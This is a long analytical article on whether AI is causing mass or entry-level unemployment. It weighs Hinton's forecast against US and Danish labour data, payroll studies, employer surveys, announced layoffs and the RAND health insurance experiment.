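There is little sign of a wave of layoffs. In October 2026, about 3.2 million people were unemployed because they had lost a job or finished a temporary one, slightly fewer than in August and less than 2% of the labour force. Office work has not collapsed either. Professional and business services, which include law firms, accountants and office support, have added 269,000 jobs since October 2025. But the information industry, which includes publishers and software companies, lost 33,000 between August and October.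 The unemployment rate among people aged 25 and over with a university degree was only 2.6%.

### Comparing occupations

To separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates and immigration, researchers check whether occupations highly exposed to AI are doing worse than the rest. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explained that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most at risk should employ fewer people.

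The Budget Lab at Yale, a nonpartisan research centre, tracks how the mix of occupations changes, using the same monthly household survey that produces the unemployment rate. Its dissimilarity index adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment and halves the total:

D = ½ × Σ |share now − share then|

Suppose 40 of every 100 workers have office jobs and 60 have other jobs, and a few years later the numbers are 35 and 65. Each group's share has changed by five percentage points, and the index is half the sum of those changes, or 5%. This means five of every 100 workers would have to move back to office jobs to restore the old mix.

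An October 2025 analysis of the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch found labor market changes similar to those when personal computers and the early internet arrived, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). The next update, covered by Fortune in February 2026, found that change had not sped up much and that people from occupations highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer than before. A further Budget Lab study in 2026, by Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn, adjusted for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and again found no relationship between exposure and overall employment.

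This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but the index doesn't detect job losses spread evenly across occupations. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, the mix would stay the same and the index would be zero. The household survey also covers only about 60,000 households, so it can miss small changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in total employment as statistically significant only if it is at least about 650,000.

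A more direct test compares unemployment rates. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, divides workers into fifths by how exposed their occupation is to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were the main cause of the rise, unemployment should have risen clearly more in the most exposed fifth.

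But this test can miss people who have never had a job, including some graduates, because unemployment figures by occupation classify people by their last job. In October 2026, 778,000 unemployed Americans were looking for their first job. The exposure scores also date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### Newer data on how people use AI

Payroll records cover far more workers than the household survey. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. In November 2022, these firms employed 4.6 million people in more than 730 occupations. From then until April 2026, employment grew by 1.1% a year in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0% a year in the least exposed fifth.

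Over those 41 months, the gap adds up to about 3%. The most exposed group made up 38.3% of the workers, so if it had grown as fast as the least exposed group, the firms would now employ roughly 56,000 more people:

0.383 × 4.6 million × 0.032 ≈ 56,000

That is 1.2% of their original workforce. Attributing all of it to AI would overstate AI's effect, because the least exposed occupations include home health aides, whose numbers would probably have grown anyway as the population aged. The sample also leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, so it misses both the start-ups that AI made possible and the businesses it forced to close.

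The Stanford Digital Economy Lab then added Anthropic's records of how people use its AI, which separate whole tasks handed to the AI from tasks people work on with it. Among the youngest workers, employment was weaker in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but had no clear relationship with working alongside the AI. This finding fits Hinton's account better than the overall figures do, though it covers only 7.4% of the workers in the sample.

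Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) also used records of actual AI use. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, but some signs of slower hiring of young workers. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring people about its product, but its chief executive has been predicting that unemployment will rise, and the finding agrees with the figures from SIEPR and Yale.

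A 2026 paper by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment grew more in sectors with greater exposure to AI, whereas other evidence suggests small losses.

### The Danish study

Two people in the same occupation may use AI very differently, and comparing whole occupations hides this. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about AI chatbots to Danish government records of each worker's earnings and hours. The surveys covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024.

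They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in two groups over time. If the pay of chatbot users rises by 6% and that of similar non-users by 5%, the method attributes the extra percentage point to the chatbot. It assumes that pay would have risen equally in both groups without chatbots.

The effects on pay and hours were close to zero for both workers and workplaces, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2% after two years. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported the same for intensive users, early adopters and workplaces that had invested heavily. The effects were this small even though most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, workers reported that they were more productive, and many had new tasks related to AI.

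This is the most convincing evidence that AI had little effect on employment in this period, because the records show what people earned rather than what they or their employers remember. But the method can't detect harm that affects chatbot users and non-users equally. If chatbots reduced the pay of every translator in Denmark by 5%, the measured difference between the two groups would be zero. The surveys also took place before companies made much use of AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own. Hinton expects AI to replace office workers as it improves, and Danish data on the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 can't refute that prediction.

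### What employers report

Surveys of firms have had similar results. In September 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the survey that Ma cited, which covers businesses in New York and northern New Jersey. Only 1% of service firms reported laying off workers because of AI in the previous six months, down from 10% a year earlier, while 35% reported retraining workers. 12% had hired fewer people because of AI, and 11% had hired more.

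The difference between 1% and 12% matters because a survey covering only layoffs would have missed most of the firms that were cutting back.

More recent surveys cover the whole country. According to SIEPR, only 5% of firms in Census Bureau data report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses. In an Atlanta Federal Reserve survey, 80% of executives said their investments in AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. SIEPR also cites a study by the payments company Ramp in which firms that adopted AI grew their workforce by 10% in two years. Growing firms may be more willing to buy new software, so the study doesn't show that AI caused the growth.

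Surveys of executives are better at finding layoffs than jobs that were never created. An executive whose firm replaced nobody may report that nothing has changed, without considering the people the firm would otherwise have hired.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Announced layoffs seem much more alarming. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. When Hinton spoke, AI was a minor reason, and employers had linked only 17,375 cuts to it in the first nine months of 2025. The table shows the counts in Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and in International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026).

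| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% |
| Cuts for all other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160%, while total job cuts fell by 41%. More than half of that fall came from government employers, who had made exceptionally large cuts in 2025. Excluding government employers, cuts fell by about a quarter.

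The AI figure is still small for the US economy. It averages about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the usual number of layoffs and dismissals. Even if all 142,393 people were still out of work, they would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the unemployment rate.

The monthly counts also vary widely. Employers attributed 1,265 cuts to AI in October 2026 and 20,992 in November. One large company can account for much of the change, and its announced cuts may take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

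Companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's part in their layoffs, a practice known as AI-washing. The forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that some were presenting layoffs as good news. An executive who attributes job cuts to AI sounds modern and efficient and avoids admitting that the company hired too many people. Investors may even reward the company.

Oxford Economics supported its suspicion by noting that AI accounted for under 5% of the job cuts employers announced in 2025, and that productivity growth had not accelerated, as it should if machines were replacing workers on a large scale. AI's share of announced cuts has since risen to about a fifth. The lack of faster productivity growth is a good argument against mass replacement, but it can't show whether AI caused the announced layoffs. If AI had replaced 142,000 of roughly 160 million workers with no loss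 of output, productivity would have risen by only 0.09%, too little to detect.

SIEPR gives two other motives for layoffs, which are to correct excessive hiring during the pandemic and to free up cash to invest in AI. If a company dismisses 1,000 people to pay for a data centre, they lose their jobs because of AI even if it can't do any of their work.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported a sensible test from Challenger and the data company Lightcast, which is whether a company's plan names the work AI will change. If an insurer says software will now read its claims forms, its former staff can check that, but they can't check a plan that mentions only "the age of AI".

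The November figures may deserve to be taken more seriously than earlier ones. AI-washing seemed most likely among technology companies, which want to advertise AI. In November, the companies blaming AI included insurers and makers of consumer products, and Andy Challenger said they were tying it to long-term plans for how the work gets done, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). AI-washing could make the count too high, but the count could also be too low because it leaves out firms that quietly don't replace staff who leave.

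### How AI could cost jobs without raising unemployment

Economists often describe unemployment as a balance between people losing jobs and people finding them. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

With s at 1% and f at 24%, the unemployment rate is 4%. Suppose AI makes firms slower to hire, so f falls to 19.2%, while employers also lay off fewer people and s falls to 0.8%. The rate is still 4%, but the average search for a job has lengthened from about four months to more than five. The Budget Lab's finding on the length of unemployment is therefore valuable, because if firms were avoiding hiring people for exposed work, those who had lost such jobs should be taking longer to find another.

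*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a job market in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people and cost 70% of a human wage. Firms expand from 250 positions to 312, but on average 12 fewer people have jobs than without AI. Even when dismissals are prohibitively expensive, five fewer people have jobs than without AI, because AI systems fill openings that would have gone to people. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but counting only layoffs would miss this effect on hiring.

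The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In October 2026, 448,000 people were discouraged workers, who wanted a job but believed none was available for them. Counting them would raise the rate from 4.1% to about 4.4%, so they are too few to hide mass unemployment. Their number was about the same in August. Shorter hours could hide some of the damage too. The number of people who worked part time but wanted full-time work rose by 339,000 in October, because more of them had employers with too little work to offer. However, the average working week stayed at 34.4 hours.

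Gains elsewhere may also offset losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) examined 72 industries. Between late 2022 and early 2026, workplaces that predated ChatGPT had a net job loss equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment, including closures, but new workplaces added even more jobs. The losses were no faster than in 2019 to 2022 and no larger in industries more exposed to AI. But according to the paper, payroll data cannot yet distinguish a slowly spreading effect from no effect.

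Job postings should react sooner. In September 2026, Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the occupations most and least exposed to AI at −29%, compared with −40% in July. Demand for the most exposed workers looks weak but has been recovering. Revelio sells workforce data, and a gap that changes this much in two months probably reflects more than AI.

### Why fast growth doesn't settle it

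The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, by the government's revised estimate, and output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The first figure is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, while the second measures change over a whole year, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much growth came from more work.

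Growth of 4.3% is compatible with three explanations. Huang could say that AI is helping companies grow and keep their staff. Someone who agrees with Hinton could reply that companies are producing much more while hardly hiring, and that layoffs will follow when demand weakens. Or much of the growth may come from building data centres, which adds to output before the AI inside them has replaced or helped any workers.

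Productivity growth is a little more informative. It is 2.1%, at the low end of its range over the past two years, so the latest data show no acceleration. If AI replaced a tenth of all workers over five years and total output stayed the same, output per worker would rise by 11%, or about 2.1% a year on top of its usual growth. Replacement at that speed should therefore push productivity growth above 4%, unless the AI did the work so poorly that total output fell.

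### What would count as mass unemployment

Hinton gave no threshold, so any choice is somewhat arbitrary. The following figures would at least distinguish AI from an ordinary recession.

| Measure | Latest figure | Evidence for mass unemployment from AI | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 10% or more while output keeps growing | Below 5% after AI does much of office work |
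| Extra rise in unemployment in the most exposed fifth compared with the least, since 2022 | −0.08 points | Several points | Still close to zero |
| Yearly productivity growth | 2.1% | Above 4% for several years | About 2% |
| Unemployed for 27 weeks or more, as a share of the unemployed | 27.6% | A sharp rise among former office workers | Former office workers soon find other jobs |

The first row matters most, because in a recession output falls along with employment. A recession can explain high unemployment without AI, as it did when the American rate reached 10% in 2009. The last row tests Hinton's claim that a clerk who loses one job will find no similar work to move to. If former clerks find jobs within a few months, he is wrong about that, even if AI took their old jobs.

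By these standards, the evidence so far is fairly clearly against mass unemployment, but it is a much weaker guide to 2030. The unemployment rate would reach 10% if about 10 million more Americans were out of work. At the 2026 pace of cuts attributed to AI, that would take about 65 years, even if none of those people ever found another job. If the cuts kept growing by 160% a year, it would happen before the end of 2030. There is no good reason to expect either outcome, because the 160% figure comes from only two years of announcements and nobody knows how many of them were really about AI.

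## Are entry-level jobs disappearing first?

AI could keep many young people out of office work without much effect on the national unemployment rate, because only a small share of workers are just starting out. Ma's article claimed in September 2025 that entry-level opportunities were already shrinking, although Hinton had not said so. Economists have since checked this against the pay records and online CVs of millions of people. Several found that companies are hiring fewer beginners for work AI does well, but it is much less clear how much of the decline AI has caused.

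### Why beginners might lose out first

New office workers usually start with the routine tasks. A junior programmer fixes bugs and a junior lawyer reads through contracts, while their managers deal with clients and awkward problems. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) calls such tasks "intellectually mundane", almost exactly Hinton's phrase "mundane intellectual labour". If AI takes over this work, beginners have the most to lose because they do so much of it.

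Beginners' knowledge is also the kind that AI reproduces best. A new accountant has learned the rules on depreciation from a textbook, and a chatbot's training data includes many such textbooks. An accountant with 20 years' experience also knows which clients tend to forget an invoice, and nobody has written that down. Economists call the first kind of knowledge codified and the second tacit.

Experiments usually find that AI helps beginners most, so one might expect companies to want more beginners, not fewer. In one customer-support experiment that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, AI raised productivity by about 14% on average, with the largest gains for novices.

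Hosseini and Lichtinger's answer is that the experiments keep people's tasks the same, whereas a company can change them. Take a law firm with 100 hours of junior work a week, 40 of proofreading and 60 of drafting. AI takes over the proofreading. It also makes the juniors 20% more productive at drafting, which now takes 50 hours, and good enough to take over 10 hours of work from senior colleagues:

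100 − 40 − 10 + 10 = 60

The firm needs 40% fewer junior hours, even though AI has made every junior better at the job. To keep them all, it would have to find two thirds more work.

Job advertisements partly support this account. At firms that had adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in advertisements for junior posts after 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that juniors were taking over senior tasks instead.

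### How a cohort shrinks without layoffs

A firm can reduce its number of juniors without dismissing any. For example, a firm might have 100 employees aged 22 to 25, 25 of each age, and another 100 aged 26 to 29. Everyone joins at 22 and stays until 30. Each year 25 people turn 26, and until now the firm has hired 25 new 22-year-olds to replace them.

| Years after the cut | Aged 22–25, if hiring falls by a fifth | Aged 22–25, if hiring stops | Aged 26–29, in either case |
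|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 75 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 85 | 25 | 100 |
| 4 | 80 | 0 | 100 |

If the firm hires 20 people a year instead of 25, it has a fifth fewer young staff after four years, although nobody has lost a job. The older group only starts to shrink in the fifth year.

The firm cut its hiring once, but the shortfall kept growing for four years. So if the number of young workers keeps falling each year, that doesn't necessarily mean AI is replacing more of them each year.

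### The payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which the three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and have revised several times. The title compares workers aged 22 to 25 to the canaries that miners used to take underground because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP's payroll records to follow full-time workers at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included between 3.5 and 5 million people each month. An earlier study had rated how far a language model could do each occupation's tasks, and they used those ratings to sort occupations into fifths, from least to most exposed. Software developers and customer service staff are in the most exposed fifth.

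Across all ages, they found no widespread job losses. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the study's main result:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

The number of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the number in other occupations. Older workers have no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations grew by about 10%.

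By the paper's new method, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. Earlier versions of the paper put the fall at 13% and then 16%, but those figures aren't comparable with the 19% because they came from a different method, which compared workers within the same firm.

Comparing workers within the same firm is useful because exposed workers may cluster in companies that are in trouble for other reasons. If a struggling software company stops hiring, its exposed and unexposed young workers should both become scarcer, so comparing the two removes the effect of the company's troubles. In the 2026 version, this method still points to a fall in the most exposed occupations, but its precision depends on which firms are included, and the results changed noticeably when Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved their data. This sensitivity is a weakness in what used to be the paper's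 headline result.

They found that the gap comes from hiring. The rate at which young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. Base pay hardly changed, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

The 19% may not apply to the country as a whole. The ADP sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations, and too few restaurants and shops. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only about two in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, but differed in schools, hospitals and government. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that changes in how the Bureau weights its survey may explain some of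 that difference. The payroll result is therefore most convincing for the office industries Hinton has in mind, and should not be applied to every young American.

Exposure also leaves a lot unexplained. In the October 2026 update of its dashboard, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that employment of young women had fallen over the past year by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but also by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, where AI can do very little of the work.

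### Where AI automates and where it assists

If AI is the cause, young workers should do worst where people hand whole tasks over to it (automating use), and Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude have already suggested this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the effects of automating use, assisting use and total use together. In an occupation where the share of automating use was unusually but not extremely high (one standard deviation above average), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The effect was under 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero after 40.

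Again, using AI to assist work had no clear effect on young workers, but it was associated with about 2 points of extra growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

This pattern is harder to explain without AI than the 19% gap, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates, for example, would hurt young people most in the occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude. The evidence that the type of knowledge matters is weaker. Young workers did worse in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but this relationship was no longer significant once Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. The faster employment growth among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge remained significant with the same control.

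### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure measures what AI could do or what people in general use it for, not whether a particular employer has adopted it. Hosseini and Lichtinger, of Harvard, looked for employers that had. They used LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They make up under 4% of the firms but account for about 16% of the jobs, because they are large.

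From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than at other firms. Senior employment showed no such break. In a stricter test, Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors inside each firm to cancel out anything that affected the whole firm, and again found a fall of about 9%. They also tracked employment from the date each adopter first posted the kind of job advertisement that identified it as one. Junior employment started to fall about two quarters after that date and was 8% lower after eight quarters.

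Slower hiring accounts for most of the decline here as well. Juniors at firms that had adopted AI were less likely to leave than juniors elsewhere, and slightly more likely to be promoted.

The study counts some firms as non-adopters even though their staff use chatbots on their own initiative, which probably makes the measured difference too small. But the study can't show how many junior jobs the country has lost, because juniors the adopters didn't hire may have found work at other firms.

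The fall also began surprisingly early, in the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old and couldn't reliably do a junior's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies stopped recruiting for posts they expected AI to take over, since it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them later. They could not test this directly. If they are right, some of the early decline came from what companies expected AI to do rather than from anything it had done, and those jobs could come back if the companies were wrong.

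Swedish evidence is similar. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2026 paper in which Magnus Lodefalk and co-authors found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5.5% compared with less exposed occupations at the same employers. ProMarket, an economics site, reported that the fall came almost entirely from reduced hiring. Swedish law makes it hard for employers to choose whom to dismiss, because they must normally dismiss the most recent hires first.

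### What else could explain it

Several other changes around the time of ChatGPT's release could also have reduced the hiring of beginners. American interest rates had started to rise in March 2022, technology companies had just finished a hiring spree, and many offices had gone partly remote. The table shows how the ADP result changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for some of these. It uses firms with records back to 2018 and compares only the most and least exposed fifths, so its starting figure differs from the 19% above.

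| What the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Allowing for interest rates makes almost no difference to the findings. Construction, which suffers most when borrowing becomes expensive, has little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found, in a separate test, that surprise changes in interest rates did not affect juniors at AI-adopting firms differently from other juniors.

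Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because one cut in hiring produced four years of decline in the example above. Companies that hired less when rates rose and never returned to their old level of hiring would still have had a shrinking young workforce in 2026.

**Over-hiring and taxes.** Technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. From 2022, they also had to spread the tax deduction for software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive. If either were the main cause, the gap should disappear when technology companies are excluded from the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded those companies, and then computer occupations at every company, and the results hardly changed. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July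 2025, and the gap has kept growing. The tax rules may well have left some young programmers without a job, but they can't explain the fall in other occupations.

A general slowdown in hiring could also make young workers' jobs look as if they were being lost to AI. People often start warehouse work at 18 and accountancy at 22. If every employer halved its hiring tomorrow, the number of accountants aged 22 to 25 would start to fall at once, while warehouses would keep their workers of that age for years because they had hired them as teenagers. Accountancy is also more exposed to AI, so AI would seem to have caused the fall even if it had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs among people aged 18 to 21 and in work that doesn't need a degree. That answers most of the objection, though their sample of teenagers is small.

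**Declines before ChatGPT.** Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and waiters couldn't. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, and has fallen by about 30 since. By November 2022 it was roughly back to its level of 2018 and 2019. If companies had only been correcting for the boom, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

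This is a good reply to the idea of a simple correction, but it doesn't rule out some other lasting change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concedes that, with the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain the earlier falls.

Allowing for the share of graduates roughly halves the gap, and in a second sample of firms the remainder is no longer statistically significant. Young graduates in general may be faring worse, perhaps because they learned less during the pandemic. Or occupations with many graduates may depend on textbook knowledge, which AI can replace, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data don't show which explanation is right, so the fairest estimate is a range from about 9 to 18 points.

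**Remote work.** It is hard to train someone over video calls, so a company with scattered staff may prefer people who already know the job. The economist Natalia Emanuel of the New York Fed gave this explanation in a 2026 study that CBS News covered. Average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, and The Daily Upside reported that remote work could explain 64% of the increase, or about 0.4 of a percentage point. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find slower growth in jobs exposed to AI that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. However, they report that Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI.

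Remote work is probably an important part of the explanation for graduates, but AI could contribute too, since a company can be reluctant to train beginners remotely and also have software that does their work. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that they could not yet say definitively whether AI was the cause.

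### Are new graduates out of work?

Unemployment among recent graduates has fallen slightly, to 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to New York Fed figures that the local news site FingerLakes1 reported in *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). The New York Fed counts people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. The rate was 5.3% a year earlier and 5.7% at the end of 2025, according to the Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*. It has barely changed since Hinton spoke to the Financial Times, and it is far below the 25% that Senator Warner warned of.

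The unemployment rate for new U.S. college graduates is still well above the 3.6% of March 2019, and above the rate for all workers. But it rose above the rate for all workers in early 2019, before the pandemic and ChatGPT, according to Olson (2026) in *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker*. AI therefore can't have started the problem, though it may have made it worse.

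*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is the most recent study to find no effect. It covers June, July and August 2026 because new graduates look for work in summer and because this might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for the effects to appear. Using the government's household survey, Fairlie and Wu found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but still showed no significant increase in 2026. A comparison of occupations gave some evidence linking unemployment to remote work.

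The household survey includes few recent graduates in any month, so Fairlie and Wu could easily miss a modest effect. But the payroll study's figures could imply a very large one. In 2022, the two most exposed fifths of occupations employed 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample. If employment in those occupations had grown by 10%, as it did in the others, they would now employ about 63, but they employ only about 51. If the missing 12 were all unemployed, the unemployment rate for the age group would be roughly 10 points higher, and Fairlie and Wu could hardly have missed that.

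Nothing like that has happened. Some of the 12 must be working in less exposed occupations or at firms outside the sample, and others may have stayed at university. Some may not be missing at all, if the ADP firms would never have grown that fast. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed. The New York Fed estimates that 42.5% of recent graduates are in jobs that don't normally need a degree, slightly more than in the previous quarter. Such a job may lead to a better one, and it isn't always badly paid.

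The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to. There is good evidence that employers have become slower to hire young people for jobs exposed to AI, and reasonable evidence that AI is part of the reason. There is very little evidence so far that AI has left young people as a group without work, which is what Hinton's forecast would require.

The job search can still be miserable. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Irene Chang, who graduated from Georgia Tech in May with an engineering degree, estimated that she had sent 450 applications and had 19 interviews without receiving an offer. Neither she nor the other applicants can know whether AI took the jobs she wanted.

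### Fewer computing students

Students seem to be responding to concerns about entry-level jobs. Enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at American four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). These figures are preliminary, with final ones due in January.

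Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, despite Huang's worry that frightening talk about AI would put young people off college. But students are choosing different subjects, and enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges.

Fear of AI may explain the decline, but the Clearinghouse doesn't ask students why they chose a subject. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) linked the decline to slower hiring of beginner programmers. Computing had also grown unusually fast, so some decline might have followed without AI, as it did after the dot-com crash. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of undergraduates in the subject rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then dropped to 555 the next year, MarketWatch (2026) reported. For graduate students, The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs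 Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions new limits on federal loans.

Whatever the cause, the decline will make later evidence harder to interpret. Most students who started a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030. If companies then employ fewer young programmers, it could be because they want fewer or because fewer are available. Starting pay would help show which, because a shortage should raise it.

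### Who trains the next generation?

A company that stops hiring beginners saves money now but will have fewer experienced people later. In the simplified firm above, the first smaller group of recruits turns 30 eight years after the cut, so managers may not notice the shortage for years.

In work that Hosseini and Lichtinger discuss, the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo describe beginners as doing routine work in exchange for training. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $70,000 a year, including the time of the people who teach her, and does routine work worth $55,000. The firm loses $15,000 a year, or $30,000 over two years of training. If she then brings in $20,000 a year more than she costs, the firm recovers its money in 18 months.

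Now an AI can do the same routine work for $5,000 a year, so the trainee's work is worth only that much. Training her costs the firm $65,000 a year, or $130,000 in total, and the firm needs six and a half years to recover the money. By then she may well have left for a competitor that trained nobody and can afford to pay her more. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others train the experienced staff it wants.

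Trainees could make up the difference by accepting much lower pay, but many couldn't afford to. Careers in law or accountancy would then go mainly to people whose parents could support them. That would widen the gap between rich and poor that worries Hinton, even if unemployment never rose.

The problem may partly solve itself. If experienced accountants become scarce, their pay will rise, and firms will have more reason to train new ones and offer contracts that keep them. AI might also speed up training, given how much it helps novices in experiments. But trainees hired in response to a shortage in 2031 won't have eight years' experience until 2039, and they can use AI to finish work without learning how to do it.

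Companies that stop training beginners will be short of experienced staff in ten years unless AI can do that work by then. Hinton thinks this is possible. If he is right, the companies will have lost very little by not training beginners, but experienced staff will lose their jobs too.

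## Is health care a safe sector?

Health care is the main exception to Hinton's forecast of mass unemployment. In The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he said that if AI let each doctor do five times as much, patients could get five times the care without paying more. He thought people would use an almost unlimited amount of care if it were free.

Ma overstated Hinton's point by reporting it as a claim that health care is the one industry that will be safe. Hinton used health care as an example of work with elastic demand, and his argument was mainly about doctors. A few sentences earlier, he had described a health service job that AI was already shrinking.

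If people get five times as much care for the same total spending, demand has an elasticity of 1 and the number of workers doesn't change. So even if Hinton is right, medicine keeps its current doctors, but there are no new doctors' jobs for people who have lost work elsewhere. For the number of doctors to grow from 100 to 120, people would have to use six times as much care and spend 20% more on it.

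### What patients do when care is free

The best test of how patients respond to price is an American experiment whose fieldwork ran from 1976 to 1982. According to RAND, the research organisation that ran it, a team led by the economist Joseph Newhouse recruited 2,750 families at six sites, which included more than 7,700 people under 65. The team randomly assigned each family to one of five types of health insurance. One made care free, three charged patients 25%, 50% or 95% of the bill up to a yearly limit, and the fifth provided care through a health maintenance organisation, which employs doctors or contracts with them.

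Random assignment matters because people who expect to be ill tend to choose generous insurance. If the families had chosen their own plans, free care would have seemed to increase demand more than it did.

Spending per person was 45% higher with free care than on the plan that charged 95%. To turn this into an elasticity, economists often measure each change against the midpoint of the two values. The midpoint of 1 and 1.45 is 1.225, so spending differed by 37%. The midpoint of 0% and 95% is 47.5%, so the price differed by 200%:

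0.37 / 2.00 = 0.18

The RAND researchers used more careful methods and arrived at about 0.2. If doctors became five times as efficient and the price fell to a fifth, an elasticity of 0.2 would mean that people used only 38% more care. The number of doctors needed would change by a factor of

5^(0.2 − 1) = 0.28

so 28 doctors out of 100 could do all the work.

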